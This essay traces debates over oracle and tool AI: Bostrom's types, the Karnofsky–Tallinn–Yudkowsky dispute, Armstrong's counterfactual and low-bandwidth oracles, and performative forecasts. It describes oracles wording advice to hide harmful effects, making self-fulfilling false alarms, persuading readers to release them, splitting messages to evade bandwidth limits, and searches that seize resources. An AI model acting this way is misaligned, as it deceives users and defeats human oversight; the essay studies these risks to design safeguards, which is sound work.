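If only confinement mattered, oracles would be the safest type, followed by genies and then sovereigns. Bostrom gave several reasons why the order is less obvious.

Oracles, genies and sovereigns could each do much of the others' work. A genie acts as an oracle if people only command it to answer questions. An oracle can replace a genie by giving step-by-step instructions or by writing a genie's program. A sovereign whose goal is to carry out the commands people would have given a genie behaves much like a genie. Bostrom concluded that the types differ more in which precautions people can take than in what they make possible. Someone who asks an oracle for a genie's program and runs it gives up the precautions that an oracle allows.

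He was also wary of giving a superintelligence a goal that differs from what its makers ultimately want. An oracle that places an unusually high value on correct answers, or on having little impact, ranks possible futures differently from its owners. With enough care this need not cause harm, but he saw a case for avoiding even a small mismatch. He thought the safety of tool AI might be illusory too.

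The oracle's owner is a separate danger. A truthful oracle that works as intended will help whoever controls it, and Bostrom thought this could give them a decisive advantage over everyone else. One reader of *Dreams of Friendliness* had already imagined someone asking how to take over the world and receiving an answer that works. An oracle doesn't need to share its users' values, so groups with opposing values could agree on the same one. This neutrality also makes the danger worse, because the oracle would help any of those groups against the rest. Accepting questions only from an approved authority doesn't solve the problem, because someone could corrupt or blackmail that authority.

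A sovereign could offer the public some protection from its owner if its makers designed it to favour no person or group and to resist later attempts to change its aims. For an oracle, Bostrom suggested a more modest measure: it would refuse any question if it predicted that answering would lead to a catastrophe. Both measures take decisions away from people, and an oracle that predicts a catastrophe wrongly could refuse a good request.

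## 2011–2014: The dispute over tool AI

Karnofsky's case for tool AI grew out of a charity evaluation that people had repeatedly asked GiveWell to do of the Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked. The institute wanted to find out how to build "Friendly" AI, a superintelligence whose goals match human ones so well that people could safely let it act, but Karnofsky questioned why it had to act at all.

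Karnofsky first discussed this with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, in a phone call in May 2011 and six weeks of emails. In the call, Karnofsky said that if a computer can calculate what would follow from various actions, its designers can make it report the results instead of acting on them (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*). Tallinn replied that the calculation itself would also have to be safe, and that the computer must not turn the planet into computing hardware to carry it out. In the emails, Tallinn still focused mostly on the process of calculation, while Karnofsky mostly considered how the computer would use the result.

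### Google Maps as a model

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) used ordinary software as its model for advanced AI. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky argued that nothing would lead Google Maps to trick anyone, because it doesn't act to increase any quantity in the world. Even software that acts can usually display its options instead. IBM's Watson answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have displayed its best candidate answers with a score for each.

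He thought this made a tool different from the oracles in the institute's writings. Those were agents either locked in a box, with goals their keepers had to hold in check, or carefully designed to want to be helpful. A tool would have no goals to hold in check. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but it wouldn't do so on purpose.

Karnofsky valued tools most for the chance they gave people to correct mistakes. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone switched on a Friendly AI, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked its design and found no fault, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them. With a tool, people could read a plan, find the flaw, change the settings and run the program again before anything happened. The 90% was a guess, and he admitted that he had no tight argument for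 it.

### Karnofsky's program, line by line

In Karnofsky's definition, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, such as money saved, given the data they already have. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the best action's likely effects and other actions that scored well, whereas the agent carries out the best action.

He had already sent Tallinn a sketch of such a tool as a computer program. In simplified form, it works like this:

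```
1  rule = what the user wants, as a way of scoring outcomes
2  for each possible action:
3      outcome = predict(action, data)
4      score = rule(outcome)
5      if this is the best score so far, remember the action
6  report(best action)
```

In the cloud-bill example, line 1 turns "cut the monthly bill" into a scoring rule, such as one point per dollar saved. Line 2 goes through the possible actions, which Karnofsky took to be a fixed list. Line 3 predicts what each action would lead to, using a fixed body of data larger than any person could absorb. Line 4 scores the prediction, and line 5 keeps the best action found so far. If deleting old snapshots would save $900 a month and deleting unattached disks $400, line 6 shows the user the snapshot deletion, broken into steps, with predictions for different times and assumptions.

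If a programmer changes "report" in line 6 to "execute", the tool becomes an agent and deletes the snapshots. The first five lines stay the same, so the agent picks the same action as the tool and makes the same mistakes. If the rule in line 1 counts dollars but not backups, the agent destroys the only backups, while the tool puts their destruction at the top of its list. The tool is safer only because someone reads the list before acting, and that helps only if they can tell from it what they would lose.

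Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose whether a system reports the result of its calculation or acts on it, provided the calculation is a separate step in the code, as it is in most modern software. He also suspected, less confidently, that intelligence always involves considering and scoring actions before taking one. He saw no reason to expect the reporting step to produce deceptive reports, since it isn't an instruction to maximise anything.

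Five days before this sketch, he had sent Tallinn an even simpler one, which predicts the result of one hypothetical action and prints the prediction. A person has to think of the action, so if nobody at the company thinks of deleting snapshots, that option never appears in its output. The longer program finds the action itself. Both programs end by showing text to a person, but the longer one takes over much more of the decision.

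### Tallinn's master program

In reply to the shorter idea, Tallinn argued that a tool of this kind would be unstable, because someone could connect it to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. The master would query the tool for the action that best served the goal, carry it out, and repeat. In his example, the query is which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. The tool only answers queries and the master is a few lines of code, but together they form a powerful optimiser, a system that steers the world towards a chosen result. The master could also request improvements to the tool's code and install them.

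Karnofsky's longer program already contained most of this master. It had the goal, the loop through possible actions and the choice of the best one, and needed only to execute that action and start again. When Tallinn asked whether he agreed that this was a rather trivial change, Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." He thought a program that could only send data might achieve less than a well-funded person with a working body, but he accepted that it would probably find ways to overpower people.

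Karnofsky's main defence was that sensible people wouldn't turn a tool into an agent. Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless someone connects it to one, which he thought was neither easy nor tempting. He expected people to let software act only once they were very confident that this was safe. Like Bostrom, he worried that an owner might misuse a tool, but he thought even a malicious owner would ask it for weapon designs before letting it act freely. In his 2012 critique, he added that a programmer reckless enough to build an agent in a race for power was unlikely to slow down to use the Singularity Institute's safety theory. He thought the remedy for this danger was security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents.

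Tallinn expected competition to weaken this restraint. If several groups had such tools, each would want its tool to spend less time waiting for a person. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist but thought it hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner would probably win before a long contest could develop.

Some readers of the critique sided with Tallinn. In the 2012 discussion thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, one pointed out that people already used agents, such as scripts that check servers and robots that clean living rooms. The reader argued that once the technology for a very capable tool existed, so would the technology for an agent, and people would want agents as much as before. The writer Gwern Branwen later turned this into an economic argument, quoted in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023), that agents would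 be more capable and valuable than tools.

Driverless taxis have since shown that people can be tempted to connect a route planner to a car after all. The master program shows that turning a tool into an agent takes little work, so the protection depends on everyone with access to the tool choosing not to do that work. It doesn't show that a tool is dangerous while it remains a tool.

### What happens inside the prediction

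Tallinn was also "definitely concerned" about the prediction in line 3. To predict a world full of people and computers, the function would need to answer almost any question an oracle could. He wondered how it would handle a very hard one, such as whether P equals NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. More computing power would help, and he wanted to know what would stop the program from trying to get it. He eventually called the function "a rug" that hid all the potential problems.

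Karnofsky replied that to compare actions, a computer must be able to estimate their consequences without performing them, as people do when they think ahead. He pictured this estimation as a formula that takes in data and an action and outputs a forecast. Computers already evaluate complicated formulas without interfering in the world. Some objected that a good predictor has to collect data, which is itself a form of action. He answered that the tool could report what data it needed and why. People could review these requests, then stop reviewing particular kinds of data collection once those had proved safe in practice.

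They also disagreed about self-improvement. Tallinn thought developers would naturally use an early version of the AI to write the next one. Karnofsky thought a tool might be unable to improve on a prediction method copied from the human brain, which evolution had developed through millions of years of trial and error. If a tool could improve itself, he thought, people could let it do so for a fixed number of rounds and then stop, which would give them a better tool.

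Karnofsky was right that predicting an action doesn't require performing it, but his formula is a strong assumption. If the function also decides which data to collect, which experiments to run and how much hardware to use, then line 3 contains a smaller program that compares possible actions, picks the best and carries it out, even though the outer program still ends in "report".

The emails ended without agreement. Tallinn thought there was less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, that the first AI with general human-level abilities would be a tool, have no side effects and never help to create another type of AI. Karnofsky thought the institute's scenario required at least as many doubtful assumptions to all be true.

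### Four unexplained parts

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) argued that a tool is easy to describe in English but hard to specify as a program. He called four parts of Karnofsky's sketch "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they worked: understanding what the user wants, predicting what actions will lead to, finding good plans without trying every possible one, and explaining the result.

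The search for plans looks like the easiest part of the sketch because line 2 tries everything, which even Google Maps can't do. Yudkowsky said he would start with A* search, a standard method that explores the most promising partial routes first. Faster versions don't guarantee the best route, only one that is worse than the best by at most a known factor. For problems in general, even this weaker guarantee is unattainable. The plan that a user receives then depends partly on the scoring rule and partly on which plans the search finds easily.

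There may be a dozen ways to cut the cloud bill by about $900 a month. If the search finds the snapshot deletion first, the company may never see a harmless plan that saves $890. Two tools with the same scoring rule and the same display can give very different advice, and the user can't tell from the display which plans the search left out.

Yudkowsky used Rubik's Cube to argue against the idea that a tool could predict by running a human method on faster hardware. Mathematicians and computer scientists took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to create a program that solves any position in at most 20. They succeeded by studying the puzzle's structure and inventing new programs, which ordinary human planning can't match. A tool that outdid them would have to do original research and write and run its own code, which would make it much less like Google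 Maps than the word "predict" suggests.

### Recommendations that nobody can verify

The last of Yudkowsky's four parts, the explanation, bears most directly on human control. He gave the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, advising a player to move a pawn or lose the game. If the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves, with a numerical rating at the end of each. In his other example, a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, but people can't work out for themselves whether the protein will fold into the shape the tool predicts.

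In both cases the output is short, the tool is honest and the user has time to refuse. But the user has no basis for deciding, like the employee who runs a script without knowing what its identifiers refer to. If the tool carried out its recommendation itself, the user could no longer refuse, but would understand the decision about as well as before.

People can sometimes test an answer they can't understand. A chess player can try a suggested move in a practice game, and a laboratory can make a proposed protein and test it on cells. Some answers need no trial, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Trials don't help with a plan that people can carry out only once, such as deleting the only backups, and a trial in the real world already carries out the plan on a small scale.

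Karnofsky thought good interfaces could close much of the gap. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's reply, he suggested a thought experiment based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal agent, which in its full form needs too much computing power to run. Programmers would leave out the part that acts, then add fixed procedures that display its plan and answer questions about the plan's effects. They would adjust the goal until the plan looked safe, then carry out the plan by other means. They would automate more of this process only once the plans had proved reliably safe.

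Yudkowsky saw two obstacles. First, AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, using programs whose internal terms need not match anything people recognise. In the cloud example, no part of its calculation need correspond to "the backups". Second, it is hard to say which effects a tool should mention. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A tool that has no information that people value music might not mention the loss, but a tool that lists every effect would never finish.

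Karnofsky answered that software developers had often overcome such obstacles. He couldn't make sense of Google Maps' raw calculations either, but the route map showed him what he needed to know. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be hard to work out why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good tools for understanding and improving its recommendations, but had not yet looked into it.

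Drivers can judge a route map because they know what roads are and roughly what can go wrong on a journey. The example applies less well to plans whose steps mean little to the user. Yudkowsky still wanted people to be able to understand parts of his own Friendly AI during its development, and he expected this to cause perhaps 30% of the total trouble.

### Scoring an explanation

Suppose the designers have to take a dozen of the tool's answers on faith, and then decide that it must produce plans people can understand. The tool would then need a way to judge explanations, and Yudkowsky argued that the two obvious ways both go wrong.

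A tool AI could judge an explanation by how well the user's beliefs match what then happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, Viliam Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction accurate and eliminates the disease at no cost.

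Or the tool could judge an explanation by the outcome it leads to. It might then tell the user something false, if believing it would make them do what the tool scores highly.

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 paper on oracles, came to a similar conclusion in *Tools versus agents* (2012). He argued that the best plan for a large goal would probably be a long series of detailed instructions, so people would have to judge it by its summary. Writing a good summary was therefore "nearly the entirety of the problem". If a summary counted as good when people in the future would agree that it had been, the top plan might be one that changes their minds until they agree. People couldn't choose the standard by comparing summaries either, because they wouldn't know the plans behind them. Armstrong thought that practising on toy problems and making spot checks gave little security.

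These dangers arise if the tool chooses its words for their effect on the reader. Karnofsky had proposed a fixed display, like a route map, that doesn't adjust its output to influence the reader. Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed procedure could handle plans and questions in ordinary language. Explaining something well may require predicting what the listener will misunderstand, and a system that can predict those misunderstandings can also exploit them.

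A reader in the 2012 discussion thread found the same ambiguity in line 3 of the program. The function might predict what would happen if people carried out an action, or what would happen if the program recommended it. In the cloud example, suppose the tool has three messages to choose from, with made-up figures for how likely the manager is to agree:

| Message to the manager | Saving if carried out | Chance of approval | Expected saving |
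|---|---|---|---|
| "Delete old snapshots, including your only backups" | $900 | 0% | $0 |
| "Delete unattached disks" | $400 | 100% | $400 |
| "Remove redundant storage" (the same snapshots) | $900 | 90% | $810 |

A tool that scores actions as if people had carried them out ranks the snapshot deletion first, at $900. The manager's reaction doesn't affect the score, so hiding the backups doesn't raise it. If the display is good, the manager sees the problem and refuses. A tool that instead scores the effect of its own message chooses the message "Remove redundant storage", because concealment raises the expected saving from $0 to $810.

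Armstrong assumed something closer to the second tool. He imagined a plan that begins by killing people one at a time. An agent could carry it out, but people following a tool's instructions would soon become suspicious and stop. The plan would therefore score badly, and the high-scoring plans would be ones that people never wanted to stop or couldn't stop in time. A reader objected that a tool would only report which plans scored highest, regardless of whether anyone adopted them. Another reader replied that this depends on what the score measures. If it includes how people respond to seeing the plan, the tool is choosing its output for the effects that output will have.

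### Software that never asks

Karnofsky had told Tallinn that nearly all existing software gives people suggestions and leaves the decision to them. Yudkowsky offered counterexamples. Computers move data around in memory, and cars adjust their fuel mixture and apply stability control, without asking the user first. Factory robots move on their own instead of displaying instructions for a worker to follow, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He thought people overestimate how often software consults them because they notice only the small part of it that does. He also argued that designers leave people out when consulting them is too burdensome or adds too little.

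In some of these cases, asking for approval would make things worse. A driver who had to approve each stability control correction would skid off the road first. But engineers can test such systems over the whole narrow range of things they do, so people exercise control in advance by setting limits. Memory management is also limited to a fixed set of actions. The examples refute Karnofsky's claim about what software usually does, but they don't show that people could safely let an open-ended planner act without asking.

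Yudkowsky wrote that whoever decides whether to build a tool AI should understand "what exactly gets accomplished by having the plans routed through a human". He had thought about this but had made little progress on stating it precisely, and he didn't claim to know how much human approval adds to safety. He therefore rejected the idea that tool AI was obviously the answer, but left open whether it might turn out to be the best design.

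### Plans that give the AI more power

In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong considered what an honest tool would recommend if someone asked it for the best way to reach a goal with their money, energy and influence. The person also has the tool itself, which may be more useful than all of those. For almost any goal, the best plan is then to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal, and this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter.

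This wouldn't have to be explicit in the plan. The plan could involve copying the tool's software into another system, or could turn the tool into an agent as a side effect of something complicated. It could also get people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice, which Armstrong considered an indirect way of making the tool an agent.

One reader objected that a tool does nothing by default, so someone who tells it to complete a limited task and stop should not expect it to create an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, but the plan can still be to turn the tool into an agent. Another reader wanted him to define the boundary between tools and agents before he speculated about one becoming the other. Armstrong agreed that the categories were unclear for intermediate cases. He could construct a toy case in which the argument worked,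 but he said the important question was how far it applied to real systems.

The argument requires only that the search considers uses of the tool itself and that these score well. The tool doesn't have to want anything, despite the essay's title. A user who recognises such a plan can refuse it, so the final "report" still gives some protection. But people might knowingly accept the plan. A company that receives a good 40-line script every month could reasonably take the advice to let the system run the next one. That decision would take a minute, and nobody would need to approve a script afterwards.

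### Strong search without an agent

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that ordinary software often fails to do what its programmers intended, and is safe mainly because it is too weak for those failures to do much damage. He was responding to an intuition close to Karnofsky's, that a more intelligent program might be built to be as passive as a spreadsheet, with no hidden goal of taking over the world.

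He described how programmers gradually hand more of the thinking over to the program. In traditional software, they have to understand a task well enough to write out every step. With a simple spam filter, they let the program adjust a few settings from examples. A better filter finds features of spam that the programmers did not specify. In the extreme case, programmers only define what counts as success, and the program searches until it finds a solution that meets that definition. An oracle or tool then reports the solution, while an agent carries it out.

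Such a search can return something that meets the definition but that nobody wanted. Bostrom illustrated this with an experiment in which researchers (Bird and Layzell, according to How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*) tried to build an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly repeating signal. They used an evolutionary search, which generates many designs, tests them and builds new ones from the most successful. They gave it no capacitors, although these seemed indispensable for the task.

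The search nevertheless found a circuit that produced the right signal. The researchers first concluded that it should not work, but eventually discovered that it was a radio. It used the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, picked up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory and amplified them. Presumably it would have failed in a room without computers.

The search kept whatever scored well on its test, and nobody had ruled out this way of scoring well. It had no other goal and no understanding of radio. The researchers were experts with a finished circuit in front of them and no deadline, yet they misjudged it at first. A user inspecting a much more complicated plan would be less likely to notice that it depends on something accidental.

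The radio also fits poorly into Karnofsky's program. The search tested its designs by configuring real hardware and measuring the result, so line 3 carried out each action instead of predicting its effect. The search found a circuit that used the neighbouring computers, which it couldn't have done in a simulation that left them out. Karnofsky's separation of calculating from acting holds only if the program predicts the results of actions rather than learning them by trying the actions in the world.

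Bostrom also thought the search itself could be dangerous. A sophisticated program may plan how to search, including what data to gather and how to use its computing power. If it is capable enough, it could find that the best plan starts with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who might interrupt it. Carrying out this plan could cause a catastrophe before the program reported anything. He thought the search methods of 2014 were much too weak for this.

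He concluded that it might be better to build agents deliberately than to let agent-like behaviour emerge by accident from a powerful search. If designers keep an agent's values separate from its beliefs, they can predict something about the outcomes it will aim for, even if they can't predict its methods. This conclusion is nearly the opposite of Karnofsky's advice, although both wanted people to be able to foresee what a system would do. The approach depends on designers specifying the right values, which Karnofsky thought was probably beyond even the best team.

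### The last line and the lines before it

Some of the objections concern the last line of Karnofsky's program, where the output either reaches a person or becomes an action. Others concern the search in lines 1 to 5, which is the same for a tool and an agent.

| Objection | Where the problem lies | What ending in "report" achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Someone adds a master program | Last line | Protection until someone makes the change |
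| Designers leave people out to save time or money | Last line | Protection while designers think review is worth the cost |
| Nobody can verify the recommendation | Both: the search is too complex for the report to convey | A right to refuse, without good grounds for using it |
| The tool picks its message for its effect | Search | Little, because the person's reaction is part of what the tool optimises |
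| The best plan gives the AI more power | Search | A chance to refuse, if the reader recognises the plan |
| The solution is unintended | Search | A chance to notice, if the flaw is visible |
| The search acquires resources while it runs | Search | Nothing, because the harm comes before the report |

Karnofsky's position is strongest for a program that works from fixed data, scores actions without regard to how people will react to the advice, and displays the result by a fixed method. Such a program could still recommend deleting the only backups, but it wouldn't select wording to hide this. The objections about search mostly concern programs that lack one of these properties. A user can't tell from the output whether a program has them.

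Karnofsky later became more worried about advanced AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he had once assumed experts had strong reasons not to worry about it, and had thought the distinction between tools and agents was probably one of those reasons. He changed his mind as he got to know AI researchers better and saw how they received *Superintelligence*.

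## 2017–2023: Oracles that gain nothing by steering their readers

One of the most serious worries in the dispute over tool AI was that a tool might select outputs for their effect on the reader. From 2017, researchers looked for ways to remove the reward for doing this, so that safety would not depend on readers noticing the manipulation. They tried changing which answers earn a reward and limiting how much an oracle can output.

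### Forecasts that change what happens

An oracle can affect the world through its readers without lying to them. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, as when a warning of rising Covid-19 cases leads a government to impose social distancing. Both are performative predictions, which change the chance of the event they predict.

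People may even respond to a prediction they haven't seen. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered participants two boxes. The first held $1. The second held $3 if a system had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both always paid a dollar more. When the researchers said that an AI had made the prediction, 41 of 100 participants took only the second box. When they said that a random wheel had determined the contents, 26 of 100 did.

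In another of their experiments, 201 people played five rounds, and the supposed AI made the same prediction every time. Its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people changed their behaviour. This was partly because, if the prediction was always "both boxes", anyone who took only the second box found it empty and had a reason to switch.

### Why accuracy can reward a false alarm

Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of failing this year if nobody publishes a forecast. If an oracle announces that it will fail with probability *p*, lenders become nervous and the chance rises to 0.1 + 0.85*p*. The oracle's makers score it by squared error. They count failure as 1 and survival as 0, subtract the forecast and square the result. The expected error is

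(0.1 + 0.85*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (0.9 − 0.85*p*)*p*² = 0.1 + 0.65*p* − 0.7*p*²

Squared error usually rewards honesty. If a forecast can't affect the outcome, forecasters minimise their expected error by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Here the forecast does affect the outcome, and the result is very different:

| Announced chance of failure | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected squared error |
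|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.100 |
| 10% | 18.5% | 0.158 |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.222 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.050 |

Two-thirds is the only forecast that matches what then happens, but it has the largest error in the table. An oracle that minimises its expected error announces that failure is certain, and the firm then fails 95% of the time. Comparing the oracle's forecasts with events wouldn't reveal the problem, because 95 in 100 such firms would fail as forecast.

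A nearly certain outcome is easier to predict than one that could go either way, so a forecaster can score better by steering events toward certainty. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways an AI could come to do this without anyone intending it. It might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers or customers might keep choosing the systems with the best records, including systems whose records are the result of steering. Or a system that learned only from past events might start to influence outcomes once people use its forecasts.

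### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and chooses one output from a set. At least one of those outputs would lead its readers to release it. Escaping earns the highest possible reward, so an oracle that maximises its reward picks such an output. Its makers could remove the incentive to persuade readers by switching it off before anyone reads the answer, but this would also remove its incentive to answer correctly.

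Their counterfactual oracle keeps the reward for being right by hiding a few answers at random:

1. People ask about something measurable, *F*, such as whether the firm fails, and the oracle gives an answer, *o*.
2. With a small probability, the system erases the answer before anyone sees it.
3. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it.
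4. Without an erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is *R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a proper scoring rule. If people read the answer, the reward is zero whatever the answer is, so the oracle gains nothing by persuading them to release it. If the system erases the answer, the answer can't influence *F*, and the oracle does best by forecasting accurately. Because the oracle has to answer before it can know whether its answer will be erased, the answer people read is the one that would score best if nobody read it.

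In the example, the firm has a 10% chance of failing after an erasure, whatever the oracle wrote. Answering "10%" gives an expected squared error of 0.09, while the false alarm of "100%" gives 0.9 and is now the worst possible answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram in which the actual state of the world no longer affects the oracle's reward.

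The design requires automated scoring that cannot be manipulated. After an erasure, people must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then forecast a world in which they read the second one's answer. The oracle learns only from erased answers, so if the system erases one answer in 100, collecting 1,000 scored forecasts takes about 100,000 questions.

### What the 10% forecast leaves out

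Printing the 10% figure in a newspaper raises the firm's chance of failing to 18.5%, so the figure is wrong once people have read it. Lenders also can't learn from it how likely failure becomes if they withdraw or extend their loans, which is what they most need to know. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who asks a question expects to read the answer, so a forecast that assumes they won't "describes the wrong world".

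To show the gap, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned between 0 and 25 if nobody saw the forecast. If people did see it, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, and an accurate published forecast would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts nobody saw, but not on published ones.

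The omission matters little if readers can't affect the outcome. A lender whose own loan is too small to matter, and who tells nobody, can rely on the 10%. But the world without the forecast may also differ from the usual one in a way nobody intended. If lenders expect a forecast every month, a missing one might alarm them, and the oracle would have to include that alarm in its figure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning.

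For warnings, the omission can be an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a simplified example in which officials impose social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above 50%, and distancing always works. No published forecast can be right, because a high one prevents the cases and a low one lets them happen. If officials do nothing without a forecast, a counterfactual oracle would predict many cases. Officials would then impose distancing and prevent them, so the forecast would be useful even though it turned out to be false.

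### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts its answers to a list. People leave out any answer that might lead to the oracle's release, or allow only messages shorter than the shortest one they consider dangerous. In the model, the answer that would free the oracle would still earn the highest reward, but the oracle can't give it. People might ask, for instance, which of several companies' shares will do best over the next week, with a reward that runs from 1 for naming the best performer to 0 for naming the worst.

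The list prevents only manipulation that requires an answer outside it. Suppose the oracle may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the firm will fail, and earns a point for being right. Suppose also that answering "yes" has the same effect as announcing 100%, and "no" the same effect as announcing 0%. "Yes" will then be right 95% of the time and "no" 90% of the time. The oracle therefore says "yes", which gives the firm a 95% chance of failing, compared with 10% if it had said "no".

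Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. The firm's case fails this test, since "no" would be the best answer if nobody heard it. They consider questions worst when an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely.

The size of the list still greatly affects what people can check. Choosing one of 1,000 listed answers conveys about 10 bits of information, because ten yes-or-no choices can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. A script of 2,000 characters, roughly the length of the 40 commands in the cloud-bill example, can carry 16,000 bits at 8 bits per character. The practical figure is lower, because most strings of that length are not working programs. But people can read all 1,000 answers before the oracle chooses one, and they could not read all the possible strings, whose number has more than 4,800 digits.

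The relevant measure is how much the oracle chooses, which can be much less than the length of its output. If engineers write and check 20 scripts and the oracle picks one, its choice conveys just over four bits, even if each script is 2,000 characters long. The company then depends on the engineers to catch any command that deletes its only backups. If they miss one, the oracle could still cause the data to be destroyed by picking the script that contains it.

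Splitting a long answer into short ones can defeat a limit on message length. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, people trust messages of up to 5 bits but need one of 1,024 answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. If people can't score the first half until they have the second, both oracles could gain by each supplying half of a dangerous message. Each half has only 32 possible versions, but people would have to check all 1,024 combinations. Each reward must also depend on only one answer, or a single oracle could do the same over several questions.

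### Plans are hard to score unread

The counterfactual design works well for a forecast because the outcome occurs whether or not anyone reads the forecast. The firm fails or survives, and the automated system compares the result with the oracle's forecast. A plan usually has no such outcome until someone carries it out. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that even the question "Will this medical treatment work?" gets a useful answer only if people test the treatment after an erasure.

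To score the script for cutting the cloud bill, an automated system would have to run it without anyone having read it. The oracle's reward would then depend on what the script did to the company's servers, which brings back the problem the design was meant to solve. A script that altered the billing records could score better than one that saved money, and command 27 could delete the backups before anyone knew the command existed.

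The automated system could instead run the script on a copy of the servers. This would show whether the commands work and how much storage they free, but it might not show that the backups mattered, because nobody loses data on the copy and needs to restore it. A person would still have to specify in advance that the backups must be kept.

In 2019, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask these oracles. His post, *Contest*, shows how they could advise on which AI safety projects to fund. A low-bandwidth oracle names a team. People fund it along with another team chosen at random, and reward the oracle if they judge after a year that its team did better. For a counterfactual oracle, people commit to funding two random teams if an erasure occurs, and ask the oracle which team would most consistently outperform others. But if there were a million projects to choose from, a random pair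 would almost never include the team the oracle names. Both methods also choose among projects that people have already devised and can judge a year later.

An oracle could produce a new plan by predicting what people would write. In the comments on Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), Wei Dai suggested asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the best future posts on an AI research forum. When its answer was erased unread, the oracle would be scored by how closely its predictions matched the real posts. A company could ask for the script its engineers would write next month if they never saw the oracle's answer. Scoring the prediction wouldn't require running the script. The company would get the script sooner, but with any mistakes its engineers would have made.

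Another commenter, cousin_it, saw a danger in having an oracle forecast long texts from a future in which people don't get its help. If a hostile AI arose in that future, it could write the text that the oracle predicts, and people in the present would read it. Forecasting only the near future reduces this risk, provided people don't pass messages back through a chain of oracles.

The researcher Paul Christiano raised a more basic objection in the same discussion. He rejected the argument that a trained model won't manipulate people because manipulation doesn't increase its reward. A reward rule determines which answers score well during training, but several kinds of model could give those answers, and they may behave differently later. Evan Hubinger similarly expected most goal-pursuing systems produced by such training to have goals that extend beyond the erased cases. The objection also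 applies to the low-bandwidth oracle, since training might not produce a system whose goals are limited to its next answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof shows what a system that maximises their reward would do, but not how to train one.

### Scoring forecasts that people do read

A different approach is to let people read the forecasts and to look for a scoring rule that rewards honest ones. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considered two ways a forecast might influence a yes-or-no event. In one, the true chance moves towards the forecast. In the other, an extreme forecast makes the result less certain, for example if supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win stay at home. For both, Chan proved that no proper scoring rule makes it optimal to report the original chance, unless that chance is 0%, 50% or 100%. Paying forecasters a fixed amount and penalising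 them when an audit finds a false report would solve this. But the auditor needs some knowledge of the true chance, and Chan could not say how to impose such a penalty on software.

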